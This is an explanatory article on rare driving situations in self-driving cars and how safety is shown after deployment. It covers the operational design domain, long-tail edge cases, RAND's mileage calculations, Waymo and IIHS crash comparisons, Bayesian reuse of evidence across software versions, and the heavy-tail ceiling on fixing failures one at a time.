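# Rare driving situations and the monitoring of self-driving cars after deployment

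## What makes driving situations open-ended

Strictly speaking, a self-driving car does all of its own driving, and nobody on board has to watch the road. The best-known operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. As of September 2026, it carried members of the public in fourteen cities, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Much of the evidence on how driverless cars behave comes from Waymo because its fleet is large and its public reports are detailed. This does not mean that its cars are worse than other companies' cars.

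Companies test self-driving cars at length before letting passengers in, but the testing always leaves something out. Any particular odd situation is unlikely on a given trip, but a large fleet makes a great many trips. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one-in-a-million events that the company's cars deal with every week, and concedes that nobody can find every unusual case by driving. This raises the question of how much of a car's safety its developer can settle before release, and what somebody must keep watching for afterwards.

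### The driving system and its limits

Engineers call the equipment an automated driving system (ADS). The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the term for hardware and software that together can perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". That wording comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for test cars, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, include in this task steering, speed control, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choices such as the destination.

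SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, which NHTSA also uses. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed together, but the human driver must stay engaged constantly, so it does not count as an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system drives in some circumstances, and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as the one in a driverless taxi, needs no human on standby but still works only in certain circumstances. A Level 5 system would work in all circumstances.

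The operational design domain, or ODD, of an ADS is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to drive, including roads, speeds, weather and time of day. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the ODD of Waymo's ride-hailing service at that time, which consisted of ordinary streets. It excluded parking lots in densely populated areas and freeways, though freeways could be added later. In California, the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the stated ODD.

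An ODD shortens the list of situations a car must handle but leaves it open-ended. A car that never drives in snow needs no training on snow. But an ODD restricts only broad conditions, and almost anything can still happen on city streets in daylight and dry weather. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman wonders whether a car would recognise a student with a stop-sign decal on a backpack as a pedestrian, a situation that no realistic ODD would exclude.

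When an ADS encounters something it cannot manage, it can bring the car to what the rules call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It can also request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, describes this as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. California's rules likewise distinguish a remote assistant from a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's assistants answer specific requests and do not continuously monitor the cars, and that the ADS can reject their advice.

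How much the cars depend on remote human help is in dispute. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry that began in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. The number of requests for help would give outsiders a rough measure of how often the cars meet something they cannot handle alone. It would be an undercount, because a car that mistakes a strange scene for an ordinary one sends no request. Koopman points out that remote help works only if the system detects that it needs help, and that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar cases.

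### How a driverless service reaches the street

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) names simulation, closed courses (private tracks) and public roads as the three basic types of testing. The same three appear in the UN regulation on automated driving that UN News (2026) reported in June. In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous event as often as they like without risk to anyone. Closed-course testing adds the physical car, and public-road testing also adds other road users.

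Road testing then proceeds in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state now requires manufacturers to test first with a safety driver at the wheel, then without a driver, before applying to run a commercial service. They must complete a minimum mileage in each test phase and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo adds a step between testing and public service. When it prepared to remove its specialists from behind the wheel in four new cities in July, it planned to carry only its own employees at first (Waymo, 2026).

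Preparation continues after a company starts carrying passengers. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), in each new city the company compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, adjusts the software where necessary, and sends out the changes in regular releases. Waymo also says it finds fewer of these peculiarities in each new city, which is plausible, though it gives no count. New weather requires separate preparation. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo made winter training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before moving into Denver. With a new model of car, the company returns to an earlier stage of testing, and its Hyundai vehicles began driving themselves in 2026 with a specialist on board. In California, a manufacturer that wants to change its approved operating conditions must update its safety case and drive more test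 miles.

Developers learn things from the driverless stage that they do not learn from the supervised stage, because a safety driver who takes over early, as a careful one should, prevents them from seeing what the system would have done next. Waymo similarly says that driverless operation reveals novel situations that human supervisors or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". If so, developers can learn part of what they need to know only after removing the safety driver.

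### Open sets, heavy tails and unfamiliar data

People in the field use several terms for unusual situations, often as though they meant the same thing. They make different claims.

Driving situations form an open set, meaning that nobody can list them all in advance, because new kinds keep appearing. The objects that may be lying in the road, for example, are an open set, while the colours of a working traffic light are a closed one.

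In a heavy-tailed, or long-tailed, distribution, a very large number of situations, each of them rare, together make up a substantial share of the risk. Koopman introduces the idea with a lottery. Someone who tried to learn the Powerball payouts by buying a million tickets would probably see no grand prize, although that is the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes are also rare per mile and matter more than everything else. The lottery also shows that a heavy tail is different from an open set, since the organisers publish every possible prize and its odds in advance. Driving is harder because its rare outcomes are enormously varied and nobody has a complete list of them.

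A situation is "out-of-distribution" relative to a particular set of training data, the recorded examples from which a machine-learning system learns patterns. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry days and rainy days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the two, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A frozen road is very different from both, and the system has no basis for a response.

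A situation can therefore be out-of-distribution without being rare. Night driving is common, but *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes it as long-tail because its data set consists mostly of daytime scenes. A situation can also be rare on the road but well represented in a system's training data. Few drivers ever see a car cut across three lanes of a freeway right in front of them, but a developer can simulate the manoeuvre thousands of times and train on the results.

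If a common situation is missing from the training data, the developer can go out and record it, and outsiders can reasonably ask why it hadn't already done so. If a situation is rare in the world, ordinary driving won't supply enough examples, so someone has to stage or simulate it, which is impossible if nobody has thought of it. Koopman deliberately groups these cases together. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that every mistake by a self-driving car is an edge case by definition, apart from those caused by equipment defects. Under this definition, a developer can't excuse a failure as "only" an edge case. But the definition also makes the term useless for distinguishing an oversight from a real surprise, meaning a kind of situation that the developer had not met or provided for. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly failed to stop for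 stopped school buses, which are an everyday sight on American roads.

Researchers have not agreed on what "long-tail" means either. *SAIL* (2026), a study of how to predict the movements of other road users, criticises the literature for lacking a clear, consistent definition of a long-tail trajectory. The data set that treats night as long-tail also includes overtaking and lane changes, because most recorded driving consists of going straight or making regular turns. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, counting an unusual person, object or event only if it makes the car do something different, such as brake or change lanes. By that test, a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement does not count unless he makes the car respond, for example by stepping off the kerb. A good score on "long-tail driving" therefore means little unless one knows which definition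 was used.

### Four kinds of rarity

The simplest kind of rare situation is a rare object. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. A rare event is a familiar object doing something unusual, such as a car cutting across three lanes. The remedy for both kinds is clear in principle. Once engineers know about the jet-fighter sign, for example, they can add pictures of it to the training data.

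New combinations of ordinary things are harder to prepare for. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. There was room to drive between them, but something looked wrong, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. Any decent set of training data would include people, dogs and leashes, but here their arrangement made the gap dangerous. With 1,000 kinds of ordinary element, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. The great majority of these make no difference to how anyone should drive, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones do.

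The last kind is a familiar thing whose meaning depends on its context. Koopman's example is the stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow". Both scenes contain the same sign, a pole and a person, so a system could identify all three correctly and still drive off at the wrong moment. Some clues could help, but none is reliable alone. The worker should be wearing high-visibility clothing but may not be, the construction site may be hidden round a corner, and a detailed map of the permanent signs may be wrong. Counting the training images would not expose the weakness either, because many of them would contain stop signs.

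Human drivers mostly cope with situations they have never met before, and a self-driving car may too. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, to help interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Waymo says that the model helps in situations far outside the standard training data, but that it is too slow to control the car and can only pass hints to the faster system that does. Probably the most important technical uncertainty here is how far such a model's general knowledge can replace specific training examples, and a few impressive cases are not enough to resolve it.

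### Why the set keeps changing

Even a perfect list of today's driving situations would go out of date, most obviously because self-driving cars expand into new places. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) observes that self-driving research relies on recordings from fleets in a handful of cities, and driving customs vary from one city to the next. Koopman gives several examples: chairs that residents put out to reserve a parking space, families who walk to worship on Friday evenings, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light turns green. Some customs also depend on the date, so a car that handles a street well in September may still encounter unfamiliar situations there on Halloween.

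Roads change too. A work zone places a temporary layout over the permanent one and can require a driver to leave the mapped lane or even cross a double yellow line. Ghosh and colleagues tested several planning programs, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, on reconstructed work zones. They concluded that following the centre of the mapped lane helps in normal driving but is probably a poor approach in work zones, so a system can make errors there by applying what it correctly learned on ordinary roads.

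The cars also change. A software update changes which situations the system handles well, usually for the better, but it can also introduce a regression, a failure in something the previous version did correctly. A list of dangerous situations therefore applies to only one version of the software, and evidence from older versions carries over only in part. NHTSA faced the same problem when it revised how it grants exemptions from vehicle standards. The agency noted that most ADS operations evolve as the technology matures, so they are poorly suited to terms that stay fixed for a vehicle's whole life.

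California's definition of a safety case suggests that manufacturers explain how their testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". A developer can show test results for the known scenarios but can only describe how it searches for the unknown ones. Koopman doubts that any amount of searching and fixing would eliminate them all. Developers keep looking after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring that checks whether the cars still meet the metrics on which the company based its approval. This will catch a decline in anything the company had already decided to measure, but a new kind of situation may not show up in those metrics, in which case somebody has to notice it in some other way.

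## How many test miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Counting crashes doesn't require a list of rare situations. A fleet that drives far enough will meet rare situations about as often as they occur, and if it handles one badly enough to hurt someone, the injury will appear in its record. This makes mileage attractive as evidence, but the number of miles needed is a drawback.

### The RAND calculation

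By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was far too few miles to compare the fleet's injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

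Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a car has a fixed chance r of causing a death in any given mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which for tiny r is almost exactly e^(−rn). If a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run, statisticians conventionally say that a clean run gives 95% confidence that the car is safer than that. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

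n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If nobody dies during testing, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is below a given level is about three divided by that level. For a level of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. This is a minimum, because any death during testing would increase the distance required.

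Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it lies below some limit. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. A 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A safer car would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be less frequent.

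Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a car must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. Their report gives two figures, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, and some accounts cite the first while others cite the second. The figures differ in statistical power, which is the chance that a car that really is 20% safer will pass the test. That chance is 50% after 5 billion miles and 80% after 11 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the 5 billion figure, but a developer planning a test would want a higher chance of passing than 50%.

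| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

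The figures in the last row depend heavily on the size of the improvement. The requirement rises to 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement in the death rate and falls steeply for a very large one. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* makes this second point against people who cite RAND as proof that nobody can ever test these cars. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, about 435 million miles with no more than one death would be enough, and the car would probably pass that test.

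Another objection is that a larger fleet could drive the miles sooner. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called RAND's figure of 400 years for the 8.8 billion miles "just silly", since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all, and a company can't justify putting 100,000 cars on the road with miles that those cars have yet to drive. He compared the problem to certifying a new airliner, where the regulator has to decide whether a particular type will be safe, knowing that most earlier types turned out to be.

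Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe, and that developers would also need methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods, and recommended pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles of autonomous driving would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that these cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

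Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It includes crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the same areas, and covers only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Because crash rates vary a good deal within a city, Waymo gives more weight in the benchmark to districts where its cars drive more. It also adjusts the benchmark for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

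On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rates are taken as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the serious ones, so the gap is too large to be explained by luck.

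An error in the benchmark might explain part of the reported reduction in injury crashes, and the confidence intervals don't account for that. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, although its own cars had similar rates in both cities. The reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mostly because the human benchmark is higher there.

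The best check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each incident. They made no allowance for unreported crashes. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, they found 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

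For injury crashes, the IIHS study found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's, even though its crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers were less than half of those Waymo uses. Such close agreement between two methods with very different assumptions makes a large error in the overall result less likely. The methods disagree about individual cities, though. The IIHS study found that police-reportable crashes fell by 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, so the city figures are not very reliable.

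Other researchers had been more sceptical before that study came out. Zipper (2026) collected their objections in a Bloomberg article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis, and that Waymo's mostly slow urban driving was not comparable with ordinary driving. The IIHS study partly addresses his first objection, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. It lends some support to his second. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that the two groups were driving on different kinds of street even with freeways excluded.

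Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, are also down by 82%. That seems to answer most of the objection. Missy Cummings of George Mason University raises a separate objection, that remote staff help the cars. The crash rate therefore measures the software and those staff together, and it may change if the company changes how much they help.

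### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that requirement applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Zipper reported in January 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the same calculation gives about 580 million miles.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than average American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. But two events are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the 95% interval around Raifman's figure runs from about a seventh of the national rate to more than four times it. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a company's count includes every fatal crash involving any of its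 cars, while a pile-up that kills one person adds only one death to the national total, however many vehicles are in it.

Raifman, Koopman and Waymo agree that the company has not driven far enough to settle the matter. Waymo therefore reports deaths only together with serious injuries. Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo gave in an earlier update, reaching that total would take more than eight years from mid-2026, though less if the fleet keeps growing.

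### Old miles and new software

Every calculation so far assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, from the first test drive to next year's journeys. Strigini concedes that such assumptions are "normally wrong", but defends the calculation as a best case. A company that hasn't driven enough miles to support its claim under constant risk certainly hasn't driven enough if the risk changes.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) point out in *Driving to safety*, the journal version of their report, that developers will improve their cars during a test lasting years, which may increase the mileage they need because the early miles were driven by a different product. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 rate.

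Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. The company argues that combining them is normal in vehicle safety research, where analysts often group several manufacturers' versions of a feature such as automatic emergency braking. Recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly, and dividing the record by version would leave too few miles in each part to analyse. Koopman would rather have companies "reset the odometer" after a major update, since the new software may be much worse than the old.

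Suppose a major update resets the mileage count for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in that distance, and Waymo's cars usually have fewer than three, so a large increase in ordinary injury crashes would probably be obvious within a week or two. By the rule of three, showing that the serious-injury crash rate is below the human one would take about 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks, without such a crash. For deaths, it would take 275 million miles, or about 16 months, without one. A fleet of this size that receives a major update more than once every 16 months will never have enough miles on any one version to show that its death rate is below the human one.

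Resetting the mileage count to zero for each new version would probably discard too much evidence, though, because a new version normally keeps much of the old one. Waymo says that it does not rely on past mileage to approve a release. It tests each new version against its own criteria and uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This use of the record is reasonable, because two hundred million miles of good results from a series of releases are stronger evidence that the company chooses releases well than that the next one is safe. The next release could contain a fault that the process has never had to catch. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the safety argument must likewise account for future releases, so developers have to maintain it after the car is on the road.

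Moving to a new city raises the same problem, even if the software doesn't change. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. A new city can also provide very little data at first. In Austin, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Waymo's analysis also leaves out freeways, where the company says its mileage is still limited.

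### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

RAND's calculation uses only the mileage. A developer also knows a good deal about a car before it goes on the road, from simulation, closed-course tests and the design of its backup systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with road miles. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and revises it as the miles accumulate. But when deaths are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can really justify.

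Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this problem by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. When there have been no deaths, the worst case is a 90% chance that the car is only just 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than the limit it has to beat. The method places the 10% there because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to detect by driving.

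Call the assessor's initial confidence θ, the engineering goal ε and the human death rate p. The death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then:

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. The required distance is 69 million miles if θ is 90%, a quarter of RAND's figure, and 476 million if θ is 10%, well above RAND's. The saving therefore comes entirely from the initial confidence, which somebody has to justify. That is difficult when the concern is unforeseen situations, because tests before release mostly cover situations that somebody has already thought of.

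In the same example, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case is now that the 90% confidence referred to an almost perfect car, because a death makes that belief very hard to keep. The size of the increase depends on how perfect the car is allowed to be, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a million billion miles. A less extreme limit would make the increase smaller.

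The method can also be applied to software updates and new cities. Suppose that version A has driven the necessary 69 million miles without a death, and the company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, B needs another 19 million miles without a death, more than a quarter of the original test. At 80% confidence, B needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. B can need more miles than A because the assessor had a strong belief about A's own safety but has a weaker belief about how B compares with A.

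Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an easier change, from winter to summer with the same car in the same city. They count driving scenarios instead of miles. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 new summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The example suggests how much value old evidence can lose even when the new conditions are probably no more dangerous, but it uses assumed values instead of a real fleet's record, and the researchers leave software updates for future work.

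Developers also have data on disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over. These are much more common than crashes, and developers can project their downward trend into the future. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that the projections are useful for planning a test programme but should not be used to make decisions about safety.

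### Whether the average is what counts

Results like Waymo's support a serious argument against dwelling on rare situations. If a fleet injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, that lower rate already includes the injuries from its strange failures. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He wants the public to judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reported. Delaying deployment can also do harm. Waymo estimated in its earlier update that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. It also cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars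 only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

Zipper objects that robotaxis may also increase the amount of driving. If they had 20% fewer crashes per mile but total driving rose by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes. With an 82% reduction per mile, however, driving would have to rise to more than five times its current level to cancel the benefit.

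Average injuries per mile are the right measure of whether Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, and the evidence that they have is strong. But that is a poor reason to stop looking for rare failures. If an update introduced a fault that caused ten injury crashes before anyone noticed, Waymo's total would rise from 183 to 193 and its headline reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, which wouldn't alert anyone watching only that percentage. The injury count also leaves out near misses, such as when a car drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing but hits no one. And a crash rate can't show how future surprises are distributed.

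Severe failures can be just as hard to see in an average. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car then drove on towards the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Most human drivers would probably have stopped. In a table of crashes this is one injury crash among many, but every Cruise car running the same software might have done the same. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month, and General Motors later closed the company.

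Shared software also undermines the assumption that each mile is a separate trial. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but if a power cut darkens the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of identical cars may make the same mistake within minutes. The miles they drive that evening are closer to a single trial of how the software handles a blackout than to hundreds of independent ones. The strength of the evidence on such emergencies depends on how many the fleet has been through, which may be only a handful even after 271 million miles.

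## The argument that fixing failures one at a time may never be enough

When a self-driving car mishandles a situation, engineers look for the cause, change the software and send the car out again. A fleet should therefore become safer as it drives, even if it hasn't driven enough miles to prove that it is safe. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that this improvement may stall, possibly before the car is safe enough.

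### The cycle of driving, failing and fixing

Suppose a self-driving car already copes with everyday traffic and fails only when something surprises it. After each failure, its engineers fix that one problem, a process Koopman calls drive/fail/fix. Each fix prevents later failures of the same kind, so its value depends on how often those failures would have happened. Fixing a problem that would have recurred every week makes the fleet noticeably safer, but fixing one that would not have recurred for a century makes almost no difference, though it may take just as much work.

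Frequent surprises tend to turn up first, so the early fixes prevent the most failures. If the remaining risk comes from a huge number of different kinds of surprise, each extremely rare, the fleet will keep meeting new ones at almost the same rate no matter how many the engineers fix. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling.

Koopman illustrated the argument with a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and goes through a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the car meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car meets only 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

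Koopman did not claim to know which of these cases describes real roads, and his slide had a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post from the same year, he wrote only that a "simplistic" version of the cycle could fail with such a distribution. He thought it would help if developers used the situations they had seen to imagine whole classes of unusual ones. He also thought cars would need some way to detect that they were in an unexpected situation.

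By 2026 Koopman was more pessimistic. He now says that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars discovering that there are too many edge cases to catch. He thinks they need to catch only enough that people will accept the remaining risk, but that this is easily a decade away, if they can get there.

A second problem he has raised is that a fix may not work even when engineers know exactly what went wrong. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. He speculates that it may be hard to find training data that will correct a faulty behavior in such a network. The 2018 example assumed that fixes work, so if he is right, the original argument was too optimistic.

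### Two worlds with the same failure rate

A smaller example shows how the stall happens. Imagine two worlds in which a new car meets one surprise per million miles. In the short-list world there are 10 kinds of surprise, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per mile. In the long-list world there are 10,000 kinds, each with a 1 in 10 billion chance per mile. Suppose engineers fix every kind perfectly the first time they see it.

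A kind with a chance p per mile stays undiscovered after n miles with probability e^(−pn). The remaining risk is the sum of p·e^(−pn) over all kinds. After 30 million miles, pn is 3 in the short-list world and 0.003 in the long-list world, with these results:

| After 30 million miles | Short list (10 kinds) | Long list (10,000 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds found and fixed, on average | 9.5 | 30 |
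| Share of the original risk remaining | 5% | 99.7% |
| Average miles to the next surprise | 20 million | 1.003 million |
| Total miles needed to cut the risk to 5% | 30 million | 30 billion |

Engineers in the long-list world fix three times as many problems as those in the short-list world and make almost no progress. At Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week, they would need 144 years to reach 5%. The number of problems a company has fixed is therefore a poor measure of its progress. A better measure is whether new surprises are becoming less frequent. In successive stretches of 10 million miles, the short-list fleet meets about six new surprises, then two, then one, while the long-list fleet meets ten each time.

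Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that developers watch for near misses and respond before a similar situation causes a loss. This would work well in the short-list world, where an unfixed kind of situation would turn up about three times in 30 million miles and might well do no harm the first time. It would hardly help in the long-list world, because the situation behind a near miss would probably never recur. Regulators would have a similar difficulty. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or defect that it can link to a pattern of losses, and one-off failures don't form a pattern.

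Real roads presumably present both surprises that recur every week and surprises that a fleet will meet once in its lifetime. After n miles, engineers have found nearly all the kinds of surprise that occur much more often than once in n miles, but hardly any of the kinds much rarer than that. Progress therefore slows as the miles accumulate, but it doesn't stop.

Suppose the kinds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of a kind falls as a power, β, of its rank. If β is 2, halving the remaining risk takes four times the total mileage. If β is 1.25, a heavier tail, it takes 32 times. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the general problem, holds that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. That is too strong for these cases, where the risk keeps falling, but needing 32 times the mileage for each halving might make further improvement impractical.

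### Estimating the rate of unseen kinds

An operator can't list the surprises it hasn't met, but it can estimate how often they will occur, using a formula known as the Good-Turing estimate:

rate of unseen kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (miles driven)

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. It works because a kind with a chance p per mile turns up exactly once in n miles with probability pn·e^(−pn). Dividing by n gives p·e^(−pn), which is also the risk from that kind that remains undiscovered. Adding this up over all kinds gives the total rate of the unseen ones, even if the number of kinds is unknown.

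After a fleet has driven 30 million miles in the short-list world, about 1.5 of the 10 kinds of surprise will have occurred exactly once. Dividing 1.5 by 30 million gives a rate of one surprise of a new kind per 20 million miles, which is correct. In the long-list world, about 30 kinds will have occurred, nearly all of them once, and the same calculation gives about one per million miles, which is also correct.

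The operator has to count repeat failures as if nobody had fixed anything. Once engineers fix a problem, the car handles the same situation correctly, so the log shows no second failure. Every kind of failure then appears to have happened only once. In the short-list world, the operator would count 9.5 kinds that happened once instead of 1.5, and would overestimate the remaining risk about sixfold. To avoid this, it would have to recognise situations in which the old software would have failed, perhaps by replaying recorded drives through that software.

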